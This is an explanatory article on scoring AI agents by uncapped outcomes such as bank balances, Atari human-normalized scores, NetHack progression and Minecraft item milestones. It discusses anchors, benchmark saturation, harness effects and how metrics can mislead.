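# Open-ended AI evaluations scored by outcomes without a fixed maximum

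## What an outcome score without a maximum is

Most tests of AI systems work like school exams. The system answers a fixed list of questions, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and the result is a percentage, so the best possible score is always 100%. Some evaluators instead put an AI system in charge of something long-running, such as a video game or a company, and record how much it has achieved by the end. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, for example, a model starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard of 23 September 2026 with an average of $15,514.70. It is hard to tell from the number alone whether that is good, because there is no maximum to compare it with.

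An outcome score measures how much an agent achieved (money, points, milestones, rank), not whether each answer was correct. The outcome is the state of things when the agent stops, which can differ from what the agent reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that writes that it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. An uncapped score is an outcome score whose formula sets no maximum, such as a bank balance.

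### Agents, runs, harnesses and anchors

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a program that lets the model act. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the predecessor of *Vending-Bench 2*, describes the simplest kind as a loop. The model reads the task and the recent history and picks a tool, such as one for sending email or checking the balance. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the history, and starts the loop again.

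A run is one complete attempt (Anthropic calls it a "trial"). A run of *Vending-Bench 2* takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and it ends early if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The same model can score very differently on two runs, so evaluators usually do several runs and publish the average or best score.

The harness is the software that gives a model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. Anthropic calls it the agent harness, to distinguish it from the evaluation harness, which launches and grades the runs. The score depends on both the model and the agent harness. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents ran a simulated software start-up for 500 days. The benchmark's own minimal harness wipes the history at the start of each simulated week and keeps only the instructions and a notes file that the agent can edit. When Chen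 and colleagues instead ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, two harnesses made for programming, the agents took far fewer turns per simulated day and did worse. The researchers suspect that the programming-oriented instructions in those harnesses were the cause, but they could not inspect them fully.

An anchor is a reference result used to interpret a raw score. It can come from a player that presses buttons at random, a human, or a rule-based baseline, which is a fixed, hand-written strategy that doesn't use a language model. An anchor can change how good a score looks. For example, the best run in *CEO-Bench* turned $1 million into $12.6 million, but a rule-based baseline with fixed prices and a few favoured customer groups made $15.8 million.

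Anchors may also be unreliable. Chen and colleagues found that baseline by trying a grid of settings and keeping the best, while the agents got no trial runs. The human anchor in the original *Vending-Bench* is the score of one person who played once, for five hours.

### Four kinds of score

The simplest outcome score is a raw quantity, such as dollars or game points, but someone still has to decide what counts toward it. Suppose an agent running a vending machine ends the year with $600 in the bank, $40 in coins inside the machine, and 100 unsold cans that cost it $0.80 each. The original *Vending-Bench* scores net worth, with stock valued at its wholesale price, so this run gets $720. *Vending-Bench 2* counts only the bank balance, so the score would be $600.

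A second kind counts milestones, which are defined points of progress in a long task. Suppose an evaluator lists twelve steps on the way to a diamond in the building game Minecraft, and an agent completes nine of them before it dies. Its score is 9, or 75%. Each step adds one point, although the tenth may be harder than the first nine combined.

Scores relative to a human put the result on a scale between two anchors. The standard version comes from research on Atari video games and goes by the name of human-normalized score:

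human-normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

A random player gets 0, the chosen human gets 1 (or 100%), and an agent that does worse than random play gets a negative number. For the game Bowling, *Agent57* (2020) reports scores of 23.1 for random play, 160.7 for the human and 251.18 for Agent57, the Atari-playing agent it presents. The agent beat random play by 228.08 points, and the human beat random play by 137.6. Dividing 228.08 by 137.6 gives about 1.66, or 166% of the human level.

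*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the random and human scores that DeepMind's researchers published in 2015 as the anchors in this formula, so results from both years are on the same scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) treats a value above 1 as suggesting superhuman ability. That interpretation needs care because the size of the value depends heavily on the gap between the anchors. In the game Assault, the human beat random play by about 520 points, so an extra 1,000 points adds 1.92 to an agent's normalized score. In Private Eye, where the gap is almost 70,000 points, an extra 1,000 points adds only 0.014.

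Averages over many tasks have the same problem. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, applied the same linear formula to ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants compete for the best solution to an optimization problem. The top 5% of tasks supplied 79% of the total score. Dong and colleagues prefer a ratio of logarithms, log(agent/baseline) divided by log(reference/baseline), capped at 3. If the baseline is 10, the reference 100 and the agent 1,000, the linear formula gives 11 and the logarithmic one gives 2. The logarithmic formula reduces the effect of outliers, but the cap gives the score a maximum again, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that its value is a convention.

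The remaining kind of score is a rank or a medal among human entrants. *MLE-bench* (2024) compares an agent's work with the leaderboards of past contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build machine-learning models. In a contest with 1,000 teams, the top 12 places earn gold (ten places plus 0.2% of the teams), the rest of the top 50 earn silver, and the rest of the top 100 earn bronze. The agent gets whatever medal its submission would have earned in the contest. The main score is the share of attempts that win any medal.

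Medals can be a poor measure of performance. In one contest that *MLE-World* (2026) uses, 150 teams share a perfect 1.0, so a submission scoring 0.99996 wins no medal and lands at the 87.7th percentile. Twelve of the 17 tasks in *MLE-World* never yielded a gold. *MLE-World* therefore ranks mainly by percentile, which still rises when an agent improves from very poor to mediocre.

### What "no maximum" can mean

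People use the phrase for three situations, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A score's formula can lack a maximum even when the task has one. Backlund and Petersson write that their score has no "defined upper limit", and that the point where the benchmark is saturated is therefore not precise, but the task itself may still have a limit. In Atari games, for example, nothing in the human-normalized formula prevents a score of 50. But in Boxing, all three agents in the *Agent57* table have exactly 100 points, or 8.3 times the human level. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall, the best two have about 864 points, or 30 times the human level. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, already wrote of a "maximum attainable score" in that game. Somebody who saw only the 30 might reasonably expect a later agent to reach 40, but the game's maximum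 prevents that.

In other cases a maximum exists, but nobody knows what it is. The score in *CEO-Bench* is cash, again with no limit in the formula. But the simulated market is finite, with 26 groups of customers, a highest price that each customer will pay, and 500 days of operation, so some result must be the best possible. Chen and colleagues loosely estimate it at $2.2 billion. They add up the revenue from every group at the highest prices the market would bear, subtract the necessary costs, and then reduce the total to account for friction such as slow negotiations. No strategy has earned anything close to that, so the figure remains a calculation and could be far off.

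Some outcome scores have a known maximum that is still far away. Examples are medal rates, which stop at 100%, and games that a player can finish, after which only speed or cost can separate two agents. The maximum can be hard to reach. According to *MLE-bench*, only nine humans had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. In practice, such a score behaves like an open-ended one until agents get close to the maximum, when it starts to behave like an exam score.

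Headroom is the gap between the best score so far and the best score possible. The best *CEO-Bench* run stands at about 0.6% of the estimated limit. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the run would still be under 6%, so the uncertainty hardly matters yet. The usual yardstick for *Vending-Bench 2* is less firm. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a short guide to the benchmark from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year. GPT-6 Astra's September average is about a quarter of that. An agent could earn more than $63,000, though, because the estimate is not a maximum.

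### Why evaluators turned to such scores

Fixed tests fill up. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its results no longer separate the top models statistically and those models are also near the highest score anyone observes. If the top models are tied but far from any ceiling, they speak of stagnation. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined, nearly half were saturated, and older ones more often. Developers then tend to drop the old tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported result for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which several models had passed 90%. (A developer can also leave a test out because of cost or marketing, so a missing score is weak evidence by itself.)

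Pass/fail agent tests have the same problem. In SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and a set of tests checks each fix. Dong and colleagues report that the top ten entries' scores spanned 19.2 percentage points in September 2024 and 3.6 points two years later. The benchmark could no longer rank the best entries well, even though each solved only 76–80% of the tasks. The last report on a flagship model to include the benchmark appeared in April 2026.

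Dong and colleagues blame much of this on how tasks are marked. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, another agent benchmark, asks for a faster version of a slow database query. The test checks the new query's running time against a threshold, then discards the time. When they re-ran 13 tasks of this type and kept the measurements, three models passed every run of one task. One model's typical solution was 10.9 times as fast as the starting point, while the other two models' were 1.3 times as fast. A pass mark gives all three the same credit. On ALE-Bench, nearly half of all runs beat the median human contestant, so contest scores distinguish the leading models better than a pass mark set at that contestant's level would.

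Leaving a score uncapped helps mainly once agents have reached the human reference. On *MLE-bench*, where few runs beat the gold-medal standard, Dong and colleagues found that medals separated the leading systems more clearly than a continuous score did, because a few extreme values made differences in the continuous score harder to see.

Some evaluators also chose open-ended tasks for a reason unrelated to score ceilings. Backlund and Petersson wanted to measure long-horizon coherence, the ability to keep pursuing a goal sensibly over thousands of steps. They chose a business whose daily tasks are all easy, so that failure would come from a loss of coherence. A list of separate questions can't test this ability because it doesn't require pursuing one goal throughout.

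A reader can understand a percentage on an exam with little background. To interpret an outcome score, a reader needs to know what it measures, how noisy it is, and how much higher it could go. GPT-5.6 Sol's result in *CEO-Bench* is an example. Its score of $11.3 million is the best of three runs, and in the other two the company went bankrupt around day 190. Counting a bankruptcy as zero, the average is about $3.8 million. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but its best run ended with $365,346, less than it started with. Which of the two is the better manager depends on whether the score is supposed to measure peak profit or survival, and with only three runs each, neither claim is very secure. The rule-based baseline shows that the best agent could have earned at least another $3.1 million, and any claim of further room relies on the loose estimate of $2.2 billion.

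## Atari scores measured against a human player

Researchers have scored learning agents on games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, for well over a decade, and the best agents passed the human reference score in most of these games years ago. Atari therefore provides the longest record of what happens to an uncapped score once agents far exceed the reference score.

### The games and the human reference

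*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented software that lets a program play dozens of Atari games through one interface. At each step the program receives the screen image and picks one of 18 joystick actions, and its reward is the change in the game's score. Atari suited the aim of testing general competence because the games are varied, people find them challenging, and outsiders designed them, so no researcher could shape the test to fit a favourite method.

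For comparison, a beginner who had never touched an Atari 2600 played some of the games. The beginner averaged 156 points in Seaquest, a submarine game. The human reference that researchers use today has 42,054.7 points in the same game. The best learning agent that Bellemare and colleagues tested scored 665. On the human-normalized scale that is about 1,160% if the beginner is the anchor, and 1.4% with today's reference. (They did warn that they weren't trying to set an accurate human benchmark.)

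The reference used today dates from 2015, when *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, introduced the deep Q-network (DQN). This neural network takes the four most recent screen images as input and estimates how many points will follow each joystick action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and a training program corrects the network whenever the points turn out differently. The researchers trained a separate network for each of 49 games, using the same settings for all of them. Each network trained on 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play.

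The human player was a professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 runs of at most five minutes each. The tester's average score over those runs is the 100% mark. The tester used the same emulator as the agents, with the sound off, and could not pause, save or reload. DQN got more than 75% of the tester's score, the threshold Mnih and colleagues used for human level, in 29 of the 49 games. It did worst in Montezuma's Revenge, a game about exploring a labyrinth.

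"Human level" on Atari means roughly the level of one skilled person after an afternoon of playing the game. That is a usable reference point, but it is far below the best that people can do.

### Mean and median over 57 games

Later researchers settled on a set of 57 games. The obvious way to sum up an agent's results in one number was to take the mean of its human-normalized scores, which is 4,766% for Agent57, DeepMind's agent from 2020.

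A few games account for much of Agent57's mean score. In James Bond, the human reference scored only 273.8 points more than random play, while Agent57 scored 135,756 more than random play, giving it a normalized score of about 49,600%. Its normalized scores were 24,200% in Time Pilot and 23,500% in Krull. These three games make up 36% of the total across all 57, and without them the mean would be about 3,230%.

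At the other extreme, *Agent57* gives the best possible score in Skiing as −3,272, against −4,336.9 for the human, so perfect play gets a human-normalized score of only 108%. Perfect skiing would have raised Agent57's mean over the 57 games by about 0.13 percentage points, while scoring 1% more in James Bond would have raised it by 8.7 points. A researcher who wants a higher mean has little reason to work on Skiing.

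Bellemare and colleagues had the same problem in 2012 with a different normalization. One of their five learning methods had a far higher average than the others, entirely because of Zaxxon, where it scored 3,365 points and the best of their simple baselines scored 2. They noted that the median is less sensitive to outliers, and it became a standard measure alongside the mean. Agent57's median is 1,933%, its score in Yars' Revenge, which is the 29th of the 57 games when ranked by score. Multiplying its James Bond score by ten would not change the median.

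A score of zero in all 28 games below Yars' Revenge would also leave the median unchanged. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind agent, plans ahead with a learned model of the game. It has a higher mean and median than Agent57, but it scored 0.4 points in Venture, where the human got 1,187.5, and zero in Montezuma's Revenge.

DeepMind's researchers therefore also reported a capped score, which counts anything above 100% as 100% and anything below 0% as 0%. The table compares three agents from *Agent57*. The researchers built R2D2 (bandit), a variant of an older agent, for comparison.

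| Agent | Mean | Median | Capped mean | Games above the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 5,662% | 2,382% | 89.9% | 51 |
| R2D2 (bandit) | 5,462% | 2,358% | 96.9% | 54 |
| Agent57 | 4,766% | 1,933% | 100% | 57 |

The capped mean exactly reverses the order. An agent gets the highest capped mean by reaching the human reference in every game, and scoring above the reference adds nothing.

### The last games to fall

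Agent57 was the first agent to score above the human reference in all 57 games. It passed the human reference in 51 of them within its first 5 billion frames. The other six included Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, where an agent may need hundreds of actions to earn its first point, and an agent that learns only from points has nothing to learn from until then.

Skiing came last, for a different reason. The player has to pass through every gate on the way down, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the player's time, but the agent gets its reward only at the bottom. It then has to work out which of its many earlier moves caused a bad time.

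Agent57 deals with the first problem by adding a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. It trains 32 versions of its strategy, which differ in how much weight they give to this bonus and to distant rewards. A controller favours whichever versions have recently scored well in the game at hand. In Skiing, the controller quickly settled on a version that gives distant rewards a lot of weight.

Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human score in Skiing, which is about 41 years of continuous play at normal speed. It won narrowly, averaging −4,202.6, or 101% of the human level, with a spread of about 608 points around that average, several times its lead over the human. The published figure is also the best value reached during training. The results table does show Agent57 above the human in all 57 games, but it could easily have fallen short in Skiing.

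### Human world records

A year before Agent57, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, objected to the human reference. They looked up the human world records, which exist for 58 of the 61 games they used, and converted them to the usual scale. The median record was about 4,400% and the mean 99,300%. Rainbow, a leading agent of the time that combined six improvements to DQN, had a median of about 200%, and researchers had been calling such results superhuman.

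Toromanoff and colleagues then replaced the tester's score in the formula with the world record, so that 100% means matching it. Rainbow's median score fell to 2.83%. Their improved version, Rainbow-IQN, reached 3.13% and beat the record in four games.

This scale is arguably unfair to the agents. A world record is the best single result anyone has achieved, often after hours of play, while the agents' figures are averages over 100 consecutive runs. An agent could be better than the record holder on an ordinary day and still score under 100%. But a gap between 3% and 100% is too large to explain that way, and the objection to the word "superhuman" holds, because a score of 200% shows only that an agent beats one tester who had practiced for two hours.

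An agent's score also depends on the rules of the test. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed that researchers had come to test agents in very different ways. The emulator is also fully deterministic, so an agent can score well by memorizing a sequence of moves. One remedy is to make the emulator randomly repeat the agent's previous action. When Toromanoff and colleagues re-tested Rainbow with this and other recommended rules, its median on the record scale dropped from 4.20% to 2.61%, a drop nearly as large as the whole improvement from DQN to Rainbow.

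Agents have since done much better against the records. The agent in *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) beat 24 of them after a billion frames of training. Its mean human-normalized score was 10,077%, but that figure alone does not show that more than half of the records were unbroken.

### How the points stopped separating agents

The time limit was one of several features of the games and the test that limited how much the scores of strong agents differed. Many researchers ended each run after 30 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score depends mostly on how long it is allowed to play. Toromanoff and colleagues found that three leading agents had almost the same scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because all three ran out of time.

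Score counters also made it hard to compare agents. In Asterix, the counter resets to zero at one million, so a weaker agent can end up with a higher score than a stronger one. In Seaquest, Agent57, R2D2 (bandit) and MuZero all finished with between 999,976 and 999,999 points, which strongly suggests that they reached the limit of a six-digit counter. Fixed maximum scores, as in Boxing and Breakout, also made agents hard to compare.

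Removing the time limit was of limited help. Toromanoff and colleagues let runs continue for up to 100 hours, as long as the agent kept earning points, and Rainbow-IQN learned to play Asteroids indefinitely. They had to cap scores in such games at 200% of the world record to keep them from dominating the mean.

### From points to practice time

Once agents had beaten the human reference in every game, researchers turned to how much practice an agent needs. One approach counts the frames an agent takes to reach a fixed target. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) presented an agent that beat the human reference in all 57 games within 390 million frames, compared with 78 billion for Agent57. The reduction ranged from 9-fold in Road Runner to 721-fold in Skiing.

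The other approach fixes the amount of practice and compares the scores. In Atari 100k, an agent gets 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. Each step lasts four frames, so the total is 400,000 frames per game, which *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) puts at roughly two hours of human play. The human tester practised for about as long, so a score of 100% is easier to interpret than it was for an agent with decades of experience.

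Kapturowski and colleagues object that such a small budget pushes researchers toward games where the first points are easy to score. The choice of games partly supports their objection, since Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall! are not among the 26.

Researchers still use Atari 100k regularly. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 110.4% of the human level for a single model that plays all the games, and 114.2% for an earlier agent, STORM. A few high scores can again distort the average. The agent in *NASDAQ* (2026), for example, scores about 620% in Boxing and 14% in Alien. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) lists Boxing, Breakout and Krull as games that inflate the mean, and uses the average of the middle half of the scores instead.

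### Language models at the joystick

Researchers now also use Atari to test general-purpose models that were not trained on a particular game. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests models that read both text and images on 20 games. Each model is given the rules and plays in 30-second runs. The game pauses while the model computes its next move, so slow models are not at a disadvantage.

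GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average ranks. Sixteen of the games also had small agents trained only on that game, and these came first in 14. The language models often misjudged motion. On separate questions about which way something was moving, they were right 47–74% of the time. All of the models predate GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may have narrowed since.

The run has a short, fixed length because a model that plays until the game is over can score more by surviving longer. In the shooting game Phoenix, Fu and colleagues added a warning to the prompt that avoiding bombs was the top priority. Gemini 2.5 Flash then played more cautiously, survived longer, and raised its average score from 177.9 to 195.4 points. With a fixed 30 seconds and an immediate restart after each loss, staying alive does not add playing time.

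They also ran three checks on whether each game's points could be used to distinguish between models. The best model had to clearly beat random play, the top quarter of systems had to clearly beat the bottom quarter, and differences between systems had to be large compared with the variation between runs. Eighteen of the 20 games passed at least two checks, and the other two passed one.

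## NetHack: game score and progress through the dungeon

NetHack is a turn-based text-terminal game from 1987 that generates a new dungeon for every playthrough. An agent therefore can't do well by memorizing moves, as it can in Atari games. The player guides a hero down through more than 50 levels of monsters, traps and objects, drawn as letters and symbols. The aim is to find the Amulet of Yendor near the bottom, carry it back up, cross five very hard final levels and offer it to a god. Players call this ascending. Death is permanent, and the next game starts at the top of a new dungeon.

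Few players win NetHack. According to Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020), in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, experts who win usually need tens of thousands of turns, and an average winning game can easily take hundreds of thousands. The dangers also combine. To get past Medusa, for example, the hero must cross water that rusts armour and erases scrolls, then avoid her gaze, which kills instantly, by wearing a towel over the eyes or holding up a mirror. Kenny (2026), in *It's 2026. Can LLMs Play Nethack Yet?*, describes building an agent for the game after playing it on and off for years without ever winning. By contrast, the record on one public server as of October 2020 was 61 wins in a row.

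### A research environment built on the game

Küttler and colleagues turned NetHack 3.6.6 into a test for learning agents without changing its rules. A program receives the contents of the screen and picks one of 93 actions, such as moving, eating or praying. The researchers would call the game solved once an agent ascends ten times in a row, with randomly chosen characters, in dungeons it has not seen before. They considered that out of reach for the foreseeable future and recommended comparing agents in the meantime by their average in-game score over 1,000 games. Researchers still used this environment in 2026, although NetHack 5.0.0, released that May, included more than 3,100 fixes and changes (LWN, *NetHack 5.0.0 released*, 2026).

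The game's score goes up when the hero goes deeper into the dungeon, kills monsters, collects gold or finds out what potions, scrolls and wands do. Only the first of these has much to do with getting closer to the Amulet. After a billion steps of training for a high score, Küttler and colleagues' monk agent averaged 748 points and reached level 5.4. Another monk agent, which they trained to explore unseen parts of the dungeon, got equally deep, to level 5.5, with a lower score, since avoiding fights earns fewer points but also keeps the hero alive.

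The score is even less informative at the end of the game. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) gives 12,200 as the lowest score with which a player can ascend, or win the game. The average over 20,000 winning human games was 6.98 million. Some experts try to win with as few points as possible.

### The 2021 challenge

Hambro and colleagues ran a public contest on the environment at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. It lasted 144 days and drew 631 submissions. Entrants could train a neural network, write a bot by hand, or combine the two. In the final phase, each team could enter up to three versions of its agent, and each version played 4,096 games, with the character varying between games. The organizers ranked agents by number of ascensions, then by median score, then by mean score. No agent ascended, so the median score decided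 the contest.

Hand-written bots took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, switched between routines for tasks such as exploring, fighting and healing, depending on the situation. For example, it ate safe, fresh corpses until full, ate stored rations when hungry, and prayed when fainting, at most once every 500 turns. Its median score of 5,300 was nearly three times that of RAPH, the best entry in the neural track. When the organizers compared the highest-scoring single games, AutoAscend's score was five times as high. RAPH used a neural network for fighting and hand-written rules for almost everything else.

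There is no equally clear margin for depth, and one would be hard to interpret because RAPH and another leading neural entry appear to have deliberately kept their heroes on the first level. A weak character can still earn points there and survives longer because the dangerous monsters are elsewhere. But the hero gets no closer to the Amulet and often starves, since there is little food to find without exploring. Some agents also quit a game once they had enough points, to save time for the remaining games. RAPH's games were recorded as ending this way, with the agent quitting, 46% of the time. Quitting makes sense when entries are ranked by median score, because raising a score that is already above the median doesn't change the median.

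AutoAscend did much better with strong characters than its median score suggests. About one in 20 of its Valkyries, one of the easiest characters to play, scored more than 30,000 points. Similar shares reached dungeon level 10 or experience level 10 (gained mainly by killing monsters), though usually not in the same games. A score of 30,000 is more than twice that of the lowest-scoring ascension, or win, yet these heroes were far from winning. Hambro and colleagues concluded that many teams had raised their scores at the expense of going deeper into the dungeon, and suggested that a future contest could count in-game achievements instead of score.

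### BALROG's progression measure

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, replaced the game's score with an estimate based on human games. BALROG is a set of six games for testing language models, of which NetHack is the hardest. The estimate uses recordings of human play from the dataset that *Dungeons and Data* (2022) introduced, and works like this:

1. For each human game, note the dungeon levels and experience levels that the player reached, and whether the player ascended.
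2. For each dungeon level, work out what share of the games that got there ended in ascension.
3. Do the same for each experience level.
4. Look up both shares for the agent's game and take the higher one.

progression = max(share of wins at the dungeon level reached, share of wins at the experience level reached)

Starting values count as 0% and ascension counts as 100%. Suppose that 8% of the human games that reached dungeon level 10 ended in a win, as did 5% of those that reached experience level 8. An agent that reaches both gets 8%, the higher of the two. Reaching experience level 9 would raise its score only if more than 8% of the human games that reached that level ended in a win.

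In one of the first published results, Gemini 1.5 Pro, playing from images as well as text, averaged 0.48% over five games, with a standard error of 0.48. The mean and standard error can only be equal if four of the games scored zero, so the fifth must have scored 5 × 0.48 = 2.4%. In that game, the best by any model in the study, the hero reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. A score of 2.4% means that roughly one in 40 of the human games that got at least as far on one of those two measures ended in ascension.

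OpenAI's o1-preview had the best average in the study, at 1.57%. Lack of knowledge was only part of the problem, because GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food even though it could explain the danger when asked.

### Results up to late 2026

Scores have risen a lot since then, but most published records are for the best of several games, and they use different harnesses. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, July 2026, later updated) collects the highest values and adds its own.

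| Model and harness | Games | Progression |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, BALROG's standard agent (2024) | 5 | 1.57% (average) |
| GPT-5.2, Kenny's harness Glyphbox (January 2026) | 37 | 12.56% (best) |
| GPT-6 Astra, BALROG leaderboard (2026) | 5 | 20.61% (best) |
| GPT-5.6, Codex with a full log (2026) | 10 first games | 25.66% (best) |
| GPT-5.6, same harness, five games in a row (2026) | 10 series | 40.8% (best) |

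A best result tends to rise with the number of attempts, so the table understates GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.2 and overstates GPT-5.6's lead over GPT-6 Astra. The harnesses also differ a lot. BALROG's standard agent sees only the last 16 observations and has no tools. Glyphbox provides ready-made commands for finding a path and exploring. Fox and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 in Codex, OpenAI's programming harness, and saved every observation and action to a file that the agent could search with code. They allowed up to 20,000 actions per game.

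The 40.8% comes from a different kind of test, in which the agent played five games in a row and kept its log from one to the next. Averaged over ten such series, GPT-5.6's best game reached 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, while the log made only a modest difference in the first game. This is good evidence that the log helps an agent learn from its earlier deaths. However, all five games in a series used the same random seed, the number from which the game generates its dungeon, so some of the gain may come from knowing that particular dungeon. Küttler and colleagues had asked for tests on unseen seeds for this reason.

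Ready-made commands can make as much difference as memory. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in September 2026, both with NetHack's basic commands and with 78 small programs for jobs such as exploring a level or fighting a monster. The programs raised the average score from 84 to 318 points, the average depth from level 1.2 to 2.9, and progression from 0.69% to 1.98%. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, reached level 4 in 84% of its 32 games with the programs and in 3% without them. The size of the average improvement depends on the measure, at 3.8-fold in points, 2.9-fold in progression and 2.4-fold in depth.

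*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, October 2026) went back to scoring agents by game points. The agents played 40 rounds of ten new games, revising their own notes and tools after each round. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Anthropic's programming harness Claude Code, improved from an average of about 2,000 points in the first three rounds to about 6,000 in the last five. This doesn't establish that Opus 5.5 has caught up with the hand-written bot AutoAscend, which scored 5,300 in 2021. AutoAscend's figure is a median over thousands of games, while Opus 5.5's is an average over 50, which is more sensitive to a few very good games.

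The other five models gained little or got worse. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from about 570 points to 420, although a GPT-5.6 model has the highest progression in Fox and colleagues' comparison. This contrast may be partly due to the harness, and partly because one study uses an average and the other a best game.

None of these agents has ascended. A win would count as 100% progression, and the best game reached 40.8%. Hand-written bots that predate the 2021 challenge, such as BotHack, often made progress by exploiting bugs in older versions of NetHack that the developers have since fixed. As of early 2022, Hambro and colleagues knew of no bot that had ascended in version 3.6.6.

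### Choosing between points, depth and progression

Progression is the most informative measure of how far an agent has come, but it should not be read as the agent's own chance of winning, because the percentages describe human players. Most people who reach dungeon level 10 have presumably built up a strong hero, but an agent can get the same credit by running down the stairs with a weak one or falling through a hole by accident. A low experience level doesn't reduce that credit, because the measure takes the higher of the values for dungeon level and experience level.

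Fox and colleagues' results allow a rough check of whether progression is the agent's own chance of winning. If it were, ten series with an average best game of 24.5% should have produced at least two or three ascensions, but there were none. The limit of 20,000 actions is partly responsible, since a complete game usually takes longer. The limit also means that the agent probably could not have reached the top of the scale in this test, however well it played.

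Depth is easier to understand than progression and doesn't depend on which human games are in the dataset. Like progression, it can overrate heroes who rush downstairs, and it also counts levels in side branches such as the Gnomish Mines, which don't lead to the Amulet. An agent's greatest depth would also stay the same while it climbed back up with the Amulet, though no agent is good enough yet for that to matter. For now, publishing depth and experience level next to progression would show whether a high progression value came from a capable hero or a quick descent.

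Points are the poorest guide to progress, because an agent can collect them on the first level and a winning game can score lower than a losing one. They are still useful for comparing weak agents. In Paglieri and colleagues' first text-only tests, seven of the 13 models had a progression of exactly 0%, and the game's score could have shown whether some of them were at least killing monsters and finding gold.

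## Minecraft: item milestones and discovery counts

Minecraft has no fixed goal, so researchers who test agents in it have to decide what counts as an achievement. The player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world of one-metre blocks, gathers materials, crafts them into tools and tries to stay alive. Some evaluators count milestones on the way to one valuable item, usually a diamond, while others count the different items an agent finds.

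### From wood to diamond

Players call the order in which tools unlock materials the tech tree. The usual route to a diamond is:

1. Chop three logs from trees by hand and turn them into twelve planks.
2. Make a crafting table from four planks and eight sticks from another four.
3. Make a wooden pickaxe from three planks and two sticks. Without one, stone yields nothing.
4. Mine eleven blocks of stone. Three of them, with two sticks, make a stone pickaxe, and the other eight make a furnace.
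5. Mine three pieces of iron ore with the stone pickaxe and smelt them into ingots, with coal or wood as fuel.
6. Make an iron pickaxe from the three ingots and two sticks.
7. Dig down past lava and monsters to where diamonds occur, and mine one with the iron pickaxe.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, give the same quantities of wood, stone and iron in a task list for mining a diamond.

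The usual scoring divides the route to a diamond into twelve items. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of getting each item once it has the one before. It then gets the diamond in 0.8¹², or about 7%, of its runs. If the chance per step rises to 90%, the diamond rate quadruples to 28%, while the average number of items per run rises only from 3.7 to 6.5. A big jump in the diamond rate may therefore just mean that the agent has become somewhat more reliable at each step.

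Late steps are also hard to learn, because an agent can't practise them until it has done all the earlier ones. Suppose it has 444 runs to learn in. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it gets to try for a diamond in about 38 of them. At 50%, it gets that far once in 2,048 runs on average, so it will probably never get to try.

### The MineRL contests

From 2019 to 2021, teams in the MineRL contests tried to train an agent to find a diamond. The agent saw a 64-by-64-pixel image and its own inventory. In 2021, a run lasted at most 15 minutes and ended early if the agent died.

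Each item earned points once per run. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, list 1 point for a log, 8 for a wooden pickaxe, 32 for a stone pickaxe, 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for a diamond. All twelve items together are worth 1,571. The organizers wanted agents that came close to a diamond to beat agents that reliably repeated the easy steps. (BALROG's progression measure for NetHack takes its weights from human games instead.)

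The final score was an average over 100 runs, which can hide large differences between agents. An agent that makes an iron pickaxe every time but never finds a diamond scores 547. An agent that finds a diamond in 35% of its runs and gets nothing in the rest scores almost the same.

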